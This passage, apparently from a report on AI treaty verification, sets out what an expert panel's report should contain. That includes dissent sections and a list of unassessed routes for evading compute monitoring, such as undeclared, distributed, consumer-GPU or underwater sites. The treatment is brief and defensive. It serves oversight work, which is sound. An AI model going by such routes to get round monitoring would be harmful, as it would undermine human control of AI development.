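Uttley and colleagues propose 20 items that researchers should report when they consult experts, including how they chose the experts, what the facilitator did, and who paid. A treaty panel should add material that lets a sceptical government redo the calculation. Its report would contain:

- the scenario, the exact questions, the false alarm rate, and the registered plan with any departures from it
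- the experts' backgrounds and interests, with the organisers' decision on each interest
- the open dossier, and a statement that secret evidence exists
- the seed questions with their answers, and each expert's scores
- both rounds of every expert's answers, under code names, with reasons
- the pooled figures under all three rules, with and without the designer
- the conditional answers, the reasons for them, and the results for independent layers and for unknown dependence
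- the expiry date and the events that would bring it forward.

Minority reasoning needs its own section, and the dissenters should write it. If the organisers summarised the attacker's case, they might reduce it to "one expert was less confident", when her claim is that a capable laboratory could extract the keys and that nobody has funded the test. In the flame-retardant study, one advantage of elicitation was that every opinion was heard, including those held by only one or a few experts. The dissenter may have to omit technical details of the attack from the published version, but she can still state what evidence would change her mind.

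The last section lists the evasion routes that the panel did not assess and gives the reason for each omission. This panel considered only a forbidden run inside a declared data centre. It did not consider an undeclared site, a run spread across many small sites, or one on consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out of their analysis. A route can go unassessed for a long time. People had suggested underwater data centres as a way round a treaty, but when Teague and colleagues studied the idea in 2026, they found that nobody had seriously investigated whether monitors could detect such sites. The list should appear on the same page as the 83%, because that figure does not apply to a state that takes one of these other routes.
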